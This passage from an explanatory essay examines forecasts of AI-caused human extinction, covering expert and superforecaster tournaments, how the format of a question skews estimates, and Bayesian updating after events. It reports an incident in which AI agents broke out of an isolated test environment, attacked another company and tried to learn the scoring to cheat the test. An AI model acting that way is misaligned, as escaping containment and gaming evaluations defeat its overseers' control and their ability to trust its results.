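Extinction here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument had barely brought their estimates closer.

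In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. An AI did so that July. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

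Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that error doesn't show whether catastrophe or a good future is more likely. If progress makes catastrophe more likely, as the LEAP experts think, someone who expects slow progress will tend to put the risk too low. But she will also tend to underestimate how soon AI could cure diseases or make people richer. Participants whose short-run forecasts were more accurate also didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

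One of two well-known explanations for the gap is that the organisers recruited unusually worried experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's existence, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP, which recruited its experts differently, gives some support to this explanation. Its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% assuming rapid progress, while the tournament's experts gave 12% without that assumption. If the two groups of experts were alike, we would expect LEAP's figure to be higher.

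The other explanation is that superforecasters' skill doesn't carry over to this question. They proved it on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, where starting from a base rate and expecting little change usually works. That approach may fail for a forecast that runs to 2100 and concerns a technology with no close precedent. The two groups also disagree about small probabilities, 3% against 0.38%, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a track record is least informative for those.

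Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. In a smaller project in 2023, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss their views for about two months. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive and thought people would have time to respond. They could agree with Nate Soares that AI is dangerous and still think his forecast is far too high for the lifetimes of people alive today.

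### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Ordinary people's estimates depend a lot on how the question is asked. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, has described an experiment in which the institute asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Some answered with a percentage, and their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Others saw the odds of several rare events for comparison and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

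The answers in percentages are about 750,000 and 600,000 times as high as the answers in odds, though the groups had the same evidence about the future. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and has to give a percentage will probably write a small whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone giving odds can make the probability as small as they like.

The lower answers may be wrong too. The examples may have pulled people towards very long odds, and 1 in 15 million is implausibly low for all causes together. At the mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, a species has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying out by 2100. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but they also have nuclear weapons. The experiment shows that neither a public estimate of 2% nor one of 1 in 30 million should carry much weight.

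Verbal answers are even harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet the median member of the public in LEAP gave only a 35% chance to an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. If "likely" meant more than 50%, and the samples were comparable, the typical respondent would consider the end of humanity more probable than a much smaller disaster. YouGov's question had no deadline, which may explain part of the difference. Many people also probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "this worries me".

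Researchers who publish on machine learning use probabilities at work, so the choice of format probably affects them less. Grace addresses the complaint that some of her respondents say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. She treats their answers as rough estimates, useful mainly for showing that not everyone in the field is confident that AI is safe. That is sensible, because a difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey is too small to support an argument.

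### Did the summer of 2026 change the forecasts?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and Dario Amodei called for slower development a few days later.

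Some prominent people have given high estimates. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put extinction at 10% or more. Palisade says its sample isn't representative. It used its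 own contacts, and the people who agreed to speak were mostly those with something to say.

To tell whether forecasts changed over the summer, we would need answers from the same people before and after it. The big surveys don't have both. The researchers in Grace's survey answered in December 2024, and the LEAP experts had finished by 10 June. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, but it has no earlier round for comparison.

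More respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run than bad. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% (about 50 people) expected a very good or fairly good effect, while 19.4% expected a somewhat bad one and 9.7% an extremely bad one (about 30 people together). Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, a smaller share than the 51% in Grace's survey nearly two years earlier. But the questions and samples differed, and with only 103 people each share could be off by up to ten percentage points, so a moderate rise in concern could easily have gone unnoticed.

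A rise in forecasts of doom wouldn't by itself show that the availability heuristic was at work. The attack on Hugging Face was vivid, but it was also evidence about how AI agents behave when nobody is watching. Suppose you gave doom a 10% chance before July, and think such an attack was twice as likely in a world heading for doom as in any other. Your odds should then go from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises your estimate to about 18%. If you think the attack was only 1.1 times as likely, your estimate should rise to 10.9%.

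How much to change an estimate therefore depends on what you expected beforehand. A researcher who had long assumed that agents would cheat on tests in this way learned little, while someone who thought developers had such behaviour under control learned a lot. Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than the attack, because it mainly shows what one informed person believes, and among thousands of employees a few would probably resign in alarm whether or not the danger was real. The tenth news story about either event should not change the estimate, since it describes the same event as the first nine. A forecaster whose estimate rises with every headline is relying on availability, even if the first increase was justified.

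The incidents could also be a reason to lower an estimate of doom, if they lead to better precautions. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first. There were signs of such action even before July. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. In September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both spoke in favour of slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and were hopeful about its scientific benefits but worried about jobs.

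The Forecasting Research Institute could test what happened by asking the same panel its spring questions again, along with questions about dangers unrelated to AI. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found that people who had read a newspaper story about one person's death gave higher estimates for many other causes of death, whether or not they were related to the story. If the panel's estimates for asteroids and volcanoes rose along with those for AI, mood would be the likelier explanation. The change would look much more like learning if only the AI estimates rose, if they rose most among people who had not expected agents to break out of a test, and if they stayed high after news coverage faded.
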